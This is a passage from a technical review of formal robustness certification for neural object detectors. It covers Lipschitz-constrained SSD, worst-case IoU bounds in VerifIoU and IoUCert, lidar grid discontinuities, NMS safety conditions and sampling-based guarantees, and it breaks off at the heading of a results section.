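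The constraints can also be combined with training on attacked images. On Pascal VOC with a budget of 5, an attack that changes labels reduced an SSD trained this way to 38.4 and an SLipSSD to 53.7. SLipSSD did slightly worse than the SSD on the two attacks used in training. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the finished detector runs at the same speed.

Lébé and colleagues state that LipSSD is not a certified detector. Its class scores come close to having a certificate. If a candidate's score for "car" exceeds its background score by m, no image within a Euclidean distance of m/(3√2) of the original can reverse their order. But the box head is unconstrained, because it remains unclear how well Lipschitz networks can learn regression. A Euclidean input change of ε moves the features by at most 3ε, but the box head may multiply this by whatever factor its training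 produced. A candidate could therefore keep its class while its box moves off the car.

This gap may be repairable. In the standard SSD design, the box head applies a single convolution to each grid, so every offset is a weighted sum of features and can move by at most 3ε times the Euclidean length of its weights. Lébé and colleagues do not report these lengths, which may be too large for a useful guarantee. LipSSD also keeps ordinary NMS, which a proof about the final detections would have to cover.

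### Regions at every layer

A much earlier paper, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), makes the link between layers an explicit condition. It defines a region ηₖ around the original features at every layer k, with η₀ around the image itself, and requires layer k to map every point in ηₖ₋₁ into ηₖ. A proof that the class is the same throughout ηₖ then also holds for ηₖ₋₁ and, layer by layer, for η₀. In the toy detector at ε = 0.1, a feature region of ±0.1 violates the condition. A region of ±0.2 satisfies it but exceeds the ±0.175 that the score threshold allows.

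The tool searches a region by moving through it in discrete steps and checking the class at each point. This proves that the class is constant only if the steps are too small to miss a change, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing such steps is impractical. In their smallest example, the network decides whether a point lies above or below a curve, and the region is a square that extends 1.0 in each direction from (3.59, 1.11). Nine test points all had the same class, although part of the square belonged to the other class. The tool found the change only after it moved to the first hidden layer and used finer steps.

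A misclassified point at a hidden layer may also be a false alarm, because there may be no image in η₀ that produces those features. The tool therefore tries to map the point back to an image and discards the point if no such image exists.

In the experiments on images, the tool changed only selected neurons. It selected at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer of a digit classifier, and up to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 in the second layer of a large photo classifier. A change in brightness would move most of the neurons in a layer, so a region in which only the selected neurons vary does not cover it. The experiments also tested only predicted classes, not bounding boxes.

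### Lidar points that cross a cell boundary

According to *Deep learning for 3D Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Driving* (2023), PIXOR's backbone receives lidar points as a three-dimensional occupancy grid combined with an image of the reflected intensity. An occupancy cell is 1 if a point falls inside it and 0 otherwise. The cells are 10 centimetres wide, but a point close to a boundary may need to move only a fraction of a millimetre to empty one cell and fill the next. Two input values then change by 1, a Euclidean change of √2, however short the movement, so the conversion from points to grid has no finite Lipschitz constant.

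The radius of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ therefore covers only tiny changes in reflectance and point movements that leave the same cells occupied. If a scan has 20,000 points at random positions within their cells, and each can move by 1 millimetre along every axis, about 6%, or 1,200 points, are close enough to a cell boundary to cross it.

*Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that voxel detectors, which group points into grid cells, withstand most types of corruption better than detectors that read points directly. This is plausibly because most small random shifts leave a point in the same cell. The advantage may not extend to attacks, since an attacker can choose shifts that move points into different cells.

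Cell boundaries also cause problems for attackers. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) explains that a shifted point may land in a new cell, where the planned change no longer has its intended effect. This happens more often when the cells are small, so a failed attack on a detector with small cells is particularly weak evidence of robustness.

A smoother grid removes the jump. *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2020) replaces the hard assignment of points to cells with a soft one, so that gradients can reach the points. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) uses a PIXOR variant in which each point adds

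(1 − |dx|)(1 − |dy|)(1 − |dz|)

to the nearby cells, where dx, dy and dz are the distances to the cell's centre, here in cell widths. Moving one point by 1 millimetre along one axis now changes the grid by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.014. With ξ = 0.001 and a backbone constant of 1, a single point could still move by only about 0.07 millimetres. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) keeps the ordinary grid and approximates only its gradient, which helps training but leaves the jump in place.

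A verifier can also handle the ordinary grid soundly by giving the interval [0, 1] to every cell whose occupancy could change. But with 1,200 points near a boundary, there could be more than a thousand such cells, and the bounds would probably become useless within a few layers. The verifier 3DCertify, from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), avoids the grid by certifying networks that take the points directly as input. It covers transformations such as rotation and twisting, but the networks it certifies classify objects or label their parts and do not detect objects in a scene.

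### When a guarantee on features is enough

Some disturbances arise at the hidden layer itself. If a chip saves memory by storing the features as multiples of 0.002, rounding changes each feature by at most 0.001. A certificate with ξ = 0.001 covers this error without any assumption about the backbone.

A monitor can also replace the bound on the sensor, as it does for the recorded feature ranges in the Audi proof by Cheng and colleagues. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the toy detector, the difference h₂ − h₁ is the score, so limiting it would remove the loss caused by the box.

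Cheng's later monitor can also allow for a perturbation at the sensor input instead of at a hidden layer. The bounds then pass through every layer up to the monitored one, and if they become very wide, the monitor accepts almost anything. This may be why some of Cheng's monitors gave no false alarms but very few warnings.

A small change in the features can come from a large change in the scene. If a backbone hardly responds to a dark car that reflects few laser pulses, the features are nearly the same with and without the car. Suppose the labelled scene x is the empty road, its cells have zero robust loss, and x′ is the same road with the car. Lemma 2 then guarantees that the detector reports an empty road for x′ too, because the guarantee is that the output for x′ matches the label of x. That label is sure to be right for x′ only if the change at the sensor is too small to add, remove or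 noticeably move an object.

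## When a predicted box counts as stable

Lemma 2 limits the error in each box output separately. Whether the box is still good enough depends on how these errors combine, and the usual measure for that is the IoU with the true box. Write b(x′) for the box that a detector predicts on an altered image x′, and g for the true box. The predicted box is stable if

min IoU(b(x′), g) ≥ τ,

where the minimum runs over every x′ in S(x). The left-hand side is the worst-case IoU.

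A box can move and still count as stable. At τ = 0.5, the cyclist's 40-by-100-pixel box can shift sideways by up to 13 pixels if it initially matches the ground truth exactly. If its IoU with the ground truth is only 0.52 on the original image, almost any movement away from the cyclist takes it below the threshold. Few of an inaccurate detector's boxes can therefore be certified, even if its output hardly changes.

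The definition keeps the true box fixed, which is right for noise or a change in brightness because the cyclist stays in the same place, but wrong if the whole image shifts. If the image moves 20 pixels to the right, a predicted box that moves with the cyclist has an IoU of 0.33 with the old true box and looks unstable, while one that stays in place looks perfectly stable. In a 2026 commentary on *VerifIoU*, Simone Rossetti therefore proposes moving the true box with the image. For rotations, Rossetti suggests replacing it with a polygon with many corners, such as 256, because a rotated object no longer fits an upright rectangle well.

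### The naive bound

Most work on worst-case IoU assumes an image with a single object. A verifier first computes an interval for each coordinate of the predicted box, then finds the lowest IoU those intervals allow.

Let z₀, z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the left, top, right and bottom edges of the predicted box, with each zᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ, and let g₀ to g₃ be the same edges of the true box. The predicted box has the area A = (z₂ − z₀)(z₃ − z₁), and the true box has a fixed area G. The area they share is

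I = max(0, min(z₂, g₂) − max(z₀, g₀)) × max(0, min(z₃, g₃) − max(z₁, g₁)),

and the IoU is I/(A + G − I).

The naive method bounds I and A separately. The shared area is smallest when every edge of the predicted box is as far inward as its interval allows, so

I_min = max(0, min(l₂, g₂) − max(u₀, g₀)) × max(0, min(l₃, g₃) − max(u₁, g₁)).

The predicted box is largest when every edge is as far outward as possible, so A_max = (u₂ − l₀)(u₃ − l₁). The IoU rises with I and falls with A, which gives

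IoU ≥ I_min/(A_max + G − I_min).

The upper bound swaps the two extremes: IoU ≤ I_max/(A_min + G − I_max), or 1 if that is smaller.

If the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and each of the predicted box's four coordinates can be off by at most 1, the smallest shared area is 8 × 8 = 64 and the largest predicted area is 12 × 12 = 144. The naive lower bound is therefore 64/(144 + 100 − 64) = 64/180, or about 0.36, well below τ = 0.5.

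No single box has both of these areas, because a shared area of 64 requires every edge to move inward and an area of 144 requires every edge to move outward. Bounding the union more carefully would not solve the problem, since the largest box gives a true maximum union of 144, and 64 divided by 144 is still only 0.44.

### The exact minimum

We can find the true minimum by holding three edges of the predicted box still and sliding the left edge to the right. While that edge is outside the true box, moving it removes only area that the boxes do not share, so the IoU rises. Once the edge is inside, moving it also removes shared area. Suppose the shared region has width w and the predicted box extends above and below the true box by a total height of e. Moving the edge by a small distance d then removes a fraction d/w of the shared area and an area of d × e from the union. The union includes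 the shared region and the parts of the predicted box directly above and below it, which have an area of w × e, so the union shrinks by a smaller fraction than d/w and the IoU falls.

The IoU therefore has a single peak as one edge moves, and its minimum over an interval is always at one of the two ends. The same argument works for the other edges, so the worst box has every coordinate at one end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. The best box has each coordinate at the true value, or at the nearest end of its interval if the true value lies outside.

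In the example, the smallest of the 16 boxes, [1, 1, 9, 9], has the lowest IoU, 64/100 = 0.64. The largest box has an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69, and a box shifted diagonally by 1 has an IoU of 81/119 = 0.68. At τ = 0.5, the exact bound certifies the box, but the naive bound does not.

At τ = 0.5, the naive bound can certify the cyclist's box for errors of up to 3.7 pixels in every coordinate, and the exact bound for errors of up to 8.1. Moving the edges independently can reduce the IoU more than shifting the box by the same distance. Shifting the box sideways by 10 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.6, but moving each edge inward by 10 pixels leaves a box of 20 by 80 pixels and an IoU of 0.4.

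*Detection as Regression* already checked all 16 boxes in 2020, using coordinate bounds obtained by sampling noisy images. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge can end up to the right of the right edge, some combinations are not boxes, and the lower bound has to drop to 0.

The argument also assumes that boxes are upright. *COMMIT* (2024), a certification method for detectors that combine several sensors, describes a three-dimensional box with seven numbers for its position, height, width, length and rotation angle. A rotation moves several corners at once, so *COMMIT* converts the intervals for these numbers into intervals for the box's endpoints and uses those to compute a lower bound on the IoU. It splits the range of possible transformations into short intervals, computes a bound for each, and reports the smallest.

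### VerifIoU

Researchers at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, released *VerifIoU* in 2024 and published it at an avionics conference in 2025. They paired both IoU bounds with three ways of bounding the coordinates: plain interval propagation, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. CROWN substitutes linear bounds back through the network for every hidden neuron. CROWN-IBP needs less computation because it takes its hidden bounds from intervals and substitutes back only from the output.

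The study tested two simple networks, one with two convolutional layers that locates a handwritten digit and one with three that locates an airport runway. Both output just four coordinates, with no scores, anchors or NMS. The runway images came from LARD, a collection of simulated landing approaches that Lébé and colleagues also used for LipSSD. The study used 40 images for each network and τ = 0.5.

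Plain interval propagation certified no boxes. The table gives the share of boxes that the other combinations certified. "Noise" means each pixel value can change independently by up to the given size, and "brightness" means all pixel values change by the same amount.

| Task and perturbation | Size | CROWN-IBP, naive | CROWN, naive | CROWN-IBP, exact | CROWN, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise | 0.0002 | 76.9% | 97.4% | 100% | 100% |
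| Digits, noise | 0.0004 | 0% | 0% | 35.9% | 66.6% |
| Digits, noise | 0.0006 | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Runways, noise | 0.0004 | 0% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 97.2% |
| Runways, noise | 0.0006 | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Runways, noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Runways, brightness | 0.004 | 0% | 77.8% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Runways, brightness | 0.006 | 0% | 38.9% | 0% | 86.1% |
| Runways, brightness | 0.008 | 0% | 11.1% | 0% | 66.7% |

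For runway images with noise of 0.0004, CROWN certifies 25.0% of the boxes with the naive bound and 97.2% with the exact one. The exact bound achieves little when the coordinate intervals are wide, as they are with CROWN-IBP, where it certifies only 8.3%. The exact bound takes longer to compute than the naive one, but that time is negligible compared with bounding the network's outputs.

The sample is small. The noise percentages for runways fit a total of 36 images, so four of the 40 apparently dropped out, and 25.0% and 97.2% would be 9 and 35 images. The perturbations are also tiny. Noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a grey level and 0.0008 is about a fifth, both too small for an ordinary camera to record. The brightness results are more meaningful in practice, because 0.004 is about one full grey level.

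The study also followed a landing approach frame by frame with a brightness change of 0.002. The bounds were weakest when the aircraft was far from the runway, and in one frame the lower bound on IoU dropped to 0.34. That bound may just be loose, but distant objects are harder in any case because the error a box can tolerate shrinks in proportion to its size. A runway 10 pixels wide can tolerate much less error than one 100 pixels wide.

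In a real landing system, a second network would crop the image around the predicted box and locate the runway's four corners. The study estimated how much perturbation the two networks together can tolerate by taking the smaller of their certified radii. For noise, this was 10⁻⁸, the highest level at which an earlier analysis of a corner-finding network had certified every tested case. The estimate isn't yet a proof, because the second network's certificate assumes a fixed crop, while the actual crop moves with the predicted box, which can shift and still count as stable.

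### Why brightness is easier than noise

In the runway results, CROWN with the exact bound certifies more boxes at a brightness change of 0.004 than at a noise level of 0.0006. The first layer partly explains this. If every pixel rises by t, the value of an affine neuron changes by t times the sum of its weights. If each pixel can change independently by up to ε, the value can change by up to ε times the sum of their absolute values. For the edge-detecting kernel described earlier, the first sum is 0 and the second is 8, so a uniform change in brightness has no effect on this neuron. For a neuron with 864 weights of equal size and random signs, the second sum is typically about 30 times as large as the first.

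Splitting is easier too, because every neuron's value depends on the single number t. Suppose 30 neurons in the first layer can switch on or off. Each switches at one value of t, so they divide the range of t into at most 31 pieces. With free noise, the same neurons could produce up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Deeper layers add more pieces, but a verifier can still work through them in order.

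A classifier is always at least as vulnerable to noise as to a brightness or contrast change of the same size. An image in which every pixel rises by 0.004 is one of the images that noise of 0.004 allows, so a certificate for the noise also covers the brightness change. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the certificate also covers a contrast change that multiplies them by any factor from 0.996 to 1.004. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier* (2024) found an aircraft-taxiing classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. The size of that difference is useful to know, since its direction was expected.

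Reusing earlier answers also cut the number of verification queries in the classifier study by nearly 60%. A proof for one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius remains valid at every larger one.

### Anchor offsets in IoUCert

SSD and the older YOLO models output anchor offsets, which a further formula converts to a box. *IoUCert*, which Brückner and colleagues published in March 2026, is a verifier for such detectors. In YOLOv3, two of the four formulas are

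centre = (2σ(o₀) − 0.5 + p₀) × s

width = (2σ(o₂))² × p₂ × s,

where σ is the sigmoid, o₀ and o₂ are offsets from the network, p₀ is the position of the grid cell and p₂ the width of the anchor, both measured in cells, and s is the cell's width in pixels. The formulas for the vertical centre and the height have the same form. SSD uses a linear formula for the centre and an exponential for the width.

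The sigmoid and the exponential both always increase with the offset, so the ends of the offset's interval give the exact ends of the width's interval. A standard verifier would instead enclose either function between straight lines, which loses precision. For an anchor 13 pixels wide, if o₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the width lies between about 11.8 and 14.4 pixels.

The next step converts centre and width to corners, and here an ordinary interval calculation gives too loose a bound. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, and the right edge is the centre plus half the width. Suppose the true box is again [0, 0, 10, 10], each predicted centre coordinate lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and the predicted width and height lie between 9 and 11. The left edge then ranges from −1 to 1 and the right edge from 9 to 11. These are the intervals of the earlier example, where the exact minimum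 was 0.64. That minimum came from a box 8 wide, but no box permitted here is narrower than 9. The true minimum is 81/100 = 0.81.

| Calculation | Lower bound on IoU |
|---|---|
| Corner intervals, naive formula | 0.36 |
| Corner intervals, exact minimum | 0.64 |
| Centre and size intervals, exact minimum | 0.81 |

With the car threshold of τ = 0.7, only the last of these would certify the box.

Brückner and colleagues get the last row by changing coordinates. They express the problem in terms of the corners but keep the original limits. Since z₀ + z₂ is twice the horizontal centre and z₂ − z₀ is the width, the offsets limit these two quantities rather than each edge separately. On a plot of z₀ against z₂, the permitted pairs fill a tilted rectangle inside the upright one that separate intervals would give. In the example, the tilted rectangle has half the area of the upright one.

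The extremes of the IoU over this tilted region can lie at three kinds of points:

- the four corners of the region
- points where one of its four sides crosses z₀ = g₀ or z₂ = g₂, of which there are at most eight
- the true edges (g₀, g₂), if they lie inside the region.

Between these points, the IoU along each side of the region either stays constant or changes in only one direction, so its smallest and largest values occur at the points themselves. That makes 13 candidates for the horizontal edges and 13 for the vertical ones, or 169 combinations, regardless of the network's size. *IoUCert* discards those that violate the limits or do not form a box, computes the IoU for the rest and takes the smallest and largest values.

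Computing the lower bound on the IoU requires checking far fewer points. The IoU has a single peak as the box's centre moves at a fixed size, and also as its width grows around a fixed centre, so the minimum is always at one of the 16 combinations of extreme centre coordinates, widths and heights. The other candidate points are needed only for the upper bound, which a verifier uses to show that a box fails.

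Brückner and colleagues call their bounds optimal, which is true for given intervals on the four offsets. However, the offsets all depend on the same image, so some combinations within those intervals may be impossible. The bounds can therefore still be too low. When they are, the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

### What IoUCert certified

Brückner and colleagues tested each detector on 50 images that it handled correctly. The YOLOv3 tests had a limit of 30 minutes per query. The SSD and YOLOv3 detectors detect a single runway in LARD images, and the YOLOv2 detector is the small-backbone network from the verification competition. Unlike the competition's queries, *IoUCert* also bounds the box's position and accounts for every box that might have the highest score. The table shows how many of the 50 images *IoUCert* certified.

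| Detector | Input size | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 48 | 36 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 49 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 43 | 40 |

Except for the three SSD timeouts at a brightness change of 0.5, the verifier returned a negative answer for every image it did not certify. The two YOLOv3 detectors also withstood motion blur well. With horizontal blur at full strength (1.0) and a five-pixel kernel, the verifier certified 45 images for the smaller input size and 49 for the larger.

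These networks are much closer to everyday detectors than those in *VerifIoU*, because they have anchors, confidence scores and, in SSD and YOLOv3, prediction heads at several scales. The SSD has 11.3 million trainable parameters and each YOLOv3 has 8.7 million. The perturbations are also larger than in *VerifIoU*, since a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. But each perturbation is controlled by a single number. Brückner and colleagues report no results for free per-pixel noise, so the table does not show that the method could certify these detectors against it.

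The images are small compared with those from a car's camera. A 128-by-128-pixel image has 1/25 as many values as the 640-pixel street image, and a 64-by-64-pixel image has 1/100 as many. For the smaller size, Brückner and colleagues cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size, because many runways would otherwise have been too small to detect. This removes the distant runways for which *VerifIoU* had its weakest bounds. The cropping may help explain why the 64-pixel detector withstands larger changes than the 128-pixel one, despite its lower mAP (86.6% against 98.8%).

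Replacing the original max pooling with average pooling made the 64-pixel YOLOv3 much easier to verify. Brückner and colleagues trained a version with each, and their accuracy was almost the same. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the mAP was 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. At a brightness change of 0.1, the verifier certified all 50 images for the average-pooling version, taking 20 seconds on average. For the max-pooling version, it certified 41 images and timed out on nine, taking 970 seconds on average. At a brightness change of 0.3, it certified all 50 images for the average-pooling version, but for the max-pooling version it certified 15 and timed out on 33.

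### Tighter IoU bounds did not save much time

Brückner and colleagues also ran their verifier with a reimplementation of the looser bounds from *VerifIoU*. Across all boxes of the SSD at a brightness change of 0.02, their own intervals were more than 50% tighter. They report that, where the *VerifIoU* intervals were at least 0.5 wide, the tighter bounds avoided more than 95% of the branches.

The full verification runs show a far smaller effect. At the same brightness change, the SSD needed 370 branches over all 50 images with the new, tighter bounds and 378 with the old ones, and the average time fell from 114.5 seconds to 114.1. Across all the SSD and YOLOv2 tests where the comparison is meaningful, the new bounds ranged from 5.4% faster to 4.8% slower. For YOLOv2, they were slightly slower in 10 of 12 settings. The 95% figure is probably so much higher because it covers every box the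 detector proposes, and most of these don't affect the final answer.

Brückner and colleagues explain the result with a simple cost formula. Suppose the old method examines n branches, the new one avoids s of them, and the tighter IoU calculation costs an extra Δc per branch. The time saved is

s(c_opt + c_prop) − nΔc,

where c_opt is the cost of the tighter IoU calculation and c_prop is the cost of propagating bounds through the network. If s is small, there is little to gain.

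The value of s might be small because branch and bound narrows the intervals with each split, which also narrows the gap between the two bounds. In the example, reducing the maximum coordinate error from 1 to 0.5 raises the naive bound from 0.36 to 81/140, or 0.58, which passes the threshold of 0.5. One or two more splits can therefore make up for a loose formula. *VerifIoU* did no splitting that could tighten a loose bound later, so the exact formula could raise the certified share from 25.0% to 97.2%. The change of coordinates probably matters most when there is no time to split, for example during certified training.

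### IoU as extra network layers

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, build the IoU test into the network itself. Many verifiers do not support division, so they replace the condition IoU > τ with

I − τU > 0,

where U is the union. A few extra layers compute the left-hand side from the predicted box, and an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, then checks whether the result is always positive. The verifier can also trace the dependence of all four coordinates on the image, which is lost once they become separate intervals.

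The condition's expression, (1 + τ)I − τA − τG, still contains products of unknown widths and heights. If a verifier bounds I and A separately, it loses as much precision as the naive formula. In the running example with corner errors of up to 1, separate bounds give a lower bound of 1.5 × 64 − 0.5 × 144 − 50 = −26, although the true minimum is 14. Linear relaxation can do better, but products, minima and maxima all add to its error.

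Elboher and colleagues check the class and the position with two separate queries. For a single predicted box, this is equivalent to checking them together, since both conditions hold for every altered image exactly when each condition holds for every altered image. Their networks locate a digit in images of 90 by 90 pixels, a runway in 224 by 224 and a German traffic sign in 64 by 64. Each network has two or three convolutional layers, much like the networks in *VerifIoU*. The team tested 100 images per task at 17 noise levels.

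The results depend heavily on τ. For traffic signs with noise of 0.01, the verifier found 4 counterexamples at τ = 0.5, 28 at 0.6 and 58 at 0.7. With noise of 0.0001, the number of certified images fell from 100 to 84 to 55 across the same values of τ. The sign detector's mean IoU on unaltered images is 0.73, so many boxes are already close to or below the threshold at τ = 0.7.

Elboher and colleagues also compared their method with the bounds from *VerifIoU*. For the digits there were 680 queries.

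| Method | Certified | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, naive IoU bound | 207 | 0 | 473 |
| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU bound | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| IoU as extra layers, with α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 257 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that their method solves about 70% more queries than its closest rival, because it finds counterexamples, which the bounding methods do not look for. It certifies fewer boxes than CROWN-IBP with the exact bound. It also certifies fewer on the runway task, 135 compared with 263, although their own figures for that task add up to 40 queries fewer than the total. The comparison also leaves out full CROWN, which gave *VerifIoU* its best results.

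The two approaches would work better together. α,β-CROWN begins with an ordinary attack, and an engineer could run the same attack alongside any other verifier. Together, the 240 counterexamples on digits and the 240 certificates from the exact bound would settle 480 queries, compared with 423 for the extra layers alone.

Two other verifiers date from 2025. Nirala and Sarkar, at ICIP, used a form of interval propagation without branches to certify runway detection with a YOLO-based network. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza, at ICANN, used ImageStars to certify the robustness of object detectors. An ImageStar describes a set of images as one central image plus adjustable amounts of several others, with linear limits on the amounts. It can represent a brightness change exactly with one adjustable amount. Brückner and colleagues classify the networks in both studies as toy models and say that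 neither verifier supports anchors or prediction heads at several scales.

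## Competing boxes, duplicate removal and guarantees by sampling

A lower bound on IoU shows that one candidate box stays accurate, but a detector produces many candidates, and NMS determines which remain. Suppose boxes A and B are both candidates for the cyclist. Across the perturbation set, A's score lies in [0.5, 0.9] and B's in [0.7, 0.8]. These intervals overlap, so A may score higher on one altered image and B on another.

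Both boxes are 40 by 100 pixels, like the true box, and for simplicity only their scores change. A lies 5 pixels too far to the right, so its IoU with the true box is 0.78. The table shows the results on images where B scores higher, with an NMS threshold of 0.45 and τ = 0.5.

| B's shift to the right | IoU of B with the true box | IoU of B with A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.60 | 0.78 | NMS deletes A and keeps B, which is accurate enough |
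| 15 pixels | 0.45 | 0.60 | NMS deletes A and keeps B, so the cyclist disappears |
| 25 pixels | 0.23 | 0.33 | NMS keeps both boxes |

With a shift of 15 pixels, the detector misses the cyclist even though A is accurate on every altered image and always scores above τ_s = 0.25. A shift of 25 pixels makes B less accurate but does less harm, because B then overlaps A too little for NMS to delete A. The detector reports two cyclists instead of one.

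### Keeping every box that could win

Brückner and colleagues use the same two score intervals to explain how *IoUCert* handles this problem. It finds the highest lower bound on any box's score, here B's 0.7, and keeps every box whose upper bound is at least that high. A can score up to 0.9 and B up to 0.8, so both remain. A third box with a score in [0.3, 0.65] drops out because B always scores higher. The rule never drops a possible winner. It also drops as many boxes as the intervals allow, since any box it keeps would win if its own score were at its upper bound and all the others were at their lower bounds.

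*IoUCert* certifies the image if all the remaining boxes have the right class and a sufficient worst-case IoU, and the highest lower bound on the score reaches the score threshold. If none of the remaining boxes can reach the IoU threshold, the image is not robust. In mixed cases, the verifier splits the problem and tries again. If A's score really ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, splitting cannot make A the winner everywhere, and with B shifted by 15 pixels the verifier should eventually find a real failure. If the true range is narrower, splitting may show that A is the only possible winner.

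The method assumes that the image contains one object and that the detector outputs only its highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality, because every sensible post-processing step keeps the top box. This does show that a certificate also rules out a disappearance under ordinary NMS. But it doesn't show that the result is correct by their own definition, which requires exactly one box to remain. If B were 25 pixels off and scored between 0.3 and 0.4, *IoUCert* would ignore it, but ordinary NMS would keep it as a phantom cyclist.

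The assumption fails when an image contains several objects. The van's box in the street image scores 0.88. If the cyclist's score could drop to 0.85, the van's box could have the highest score, and its IoU with the cyclist is 0. A verifier could apply the rule to each class separately, as long as no box can change class, but two cyclists side by side would cause the same problem. Brückner and colleagues leave scenes with several objects, and the interactions within NMS, to future work.

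### When NMS must leave an accurate box

Liu and colleagues prove a property of NMS itself, so they don't need to replace it as Cheng does. They start from a region that contains the network's possible outputs, each output being a full list of candidate boxes with scores and classes. A box is safe if it meets two conditions:

- In every output in the region, it has the right class, a score of at least τ_s and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
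- No output in the region contains an inaccurate rival that could delete it. Such a rival has the same class, a score at least as high, an IoU of at least 0.45 with the box and an IoU below τ with the true box.

One safe box is enough to rule out a disappearance for every output in the region. If NMS keeps the safe box, the object has an accurate box. If NMS deletes the safe box, it must have kept another box of the same class that scores at least as high and overlaps the safe box by at least 0.45. By the second condition, that other box has an IoU of at least τ, so it is accurate too.

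In the example, A is safe if B is shifted by 10 or 25 pixels, but not if B is shifted by 15. *IoUCert* would certify only the 10-pixel case, because at 25 pixels B is still a possible winner and has an IoU of 0.23.

A detector can be reliable without having a safe box. Box A can fail the second condition because of a rival that a third box would always delete first. A detector might also detect the cyclist with one box on darker images and another on brighter ones, though neither box is accurate on all the images.

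To check the conditions, Liu and colleagues compute two numbers for each box: its lowest possible IoU with the true box, and the lowest possible IoU with the true box of any rival that could delete it. The first number is 0 if the box can fail the class or score condition. The box is safe if the smaller number exceeds τ. For A, the smaller number is 0.60, 0.45 and 0.78 in the three cases of the table. The highest of these smaller numbers across all boxes is a lower bound on the IoU with which the detector finds the object.

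Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches the region for the lowest IoU. It avoids division in the same way as Elboher and colleagues, by minimising the shared area minus t times the union for a trial value t. If the minimum is at least 0, the IoU is at least t everywhere in the region. Repeatedly halving the range of t gives the bound to within 0.00001. This step takes an average of 4.9 seconds per object, because simple checks remove most of the boxes beforehand.

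### Finding the output region by sampling

The proof about NMS is useful only if the region contains the network's outputs. For a full YOLO network processing 640-by-640-pixel images, Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. Their server had eight graphics cards with 32 GB each.

The 5,000 GB estimate is plausible for methods that store one coefficient per input value for every neuron. With 1,228,800 input values and four bytes per coefficient, each neuron takes about 4.9 MB, so 5,000 GB would hold the coefficients of about a million neurons. The estimate cannot apply to plain intervals, which would fit in memory but give bounds too loose to prove anything.

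Liu and colleagues therefore run the network on randomly altered images. They use the first 30,000 to measure a range for each output number, which is how far it moves from its value on the original image. They then use another 5,000 to find a single factor c by which to stretch all the ranges. Suppose that in the first batch the right edge of a box moves by up to 2 pixels and the box's score by up to 0.05. If the largest excess over any range in the second batch is 10%, c is 1.1. These two ranges become ±2.2 pixels and ±0.055, and the ranges of all other output numbers also widen by 10%.

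The method needs a manageable number of samples because it has only one unknown factor. If more than 1% of altered images produced outputs outside the stretched ranges, the chance that 5,000 random samples would include no such image is less than 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²². This bound doesn't depend on how many numbers the network outputs. Estimating a separate bound for each output number would take about a billion samples, according to Liu and colleagues.

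### Removing outputs that the network does not produce

The region lets each output number vary independently, so it contains combinations that the network never produces. If no box is safe, Gurobi returns a suspect output in which the object may disappear. The next step estimates how far this output is from the network's real outputs.

The distance to the nearest sampled output would be misleading. A YOLO network with 25,200 candidate boxes produces about two million numbers, and with so many dimensions even a real output is far from every sample. Liu and colleagues therefore first measure the distances between real outputs. For each of 3,000 altered images, they compare the output with those of ten other altered images and record the nearest distance N′ and the farthest distance F′. They then compute

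C = the largest value of N′/(F′ − N′).

For the suspect, they take 2,000 new images, measure the nearest distance N and the farthest distance F, and calculate

d = (N − C(F − N))/(1 + 2C),

or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose the distances between real outputs range from 8 to 10, so that C is 4. A suspect with distances from 8 to 10 gets d = 0, because it looks like a real output. A suspect with distances from 30 to 31 gets d = 26/9, or about 2.9. The method then removes a ball of radius d around the suspect from the region and repeats the check on NMS.

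Each round of this refinement slightly weakens the guarantee, because the network might, with a small probability, produce outputs inside the ball. Liu and colleagues use one round, which raises the IoU bounds by an average of 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the detector and radius. If there is still no safe box, the program returns "Unsafe" even though it may not have found an image on which the detector fails, so "undecided" would usually be more accurate.

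The complete procedure uses 37,000 samples per object (30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000), because the measurements of real outputs reuse earlier images. The sampled ranges and the refinement each allow a failure probability of 0.99%, for a total of 1.98%. The chance that sampling error invalidates this bound also totals just under 2%. We can therefore be 98% confident that the detector finds a certified object in at least 98% of randomly altered images.

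### Results for YOLOv3 to YOLO11

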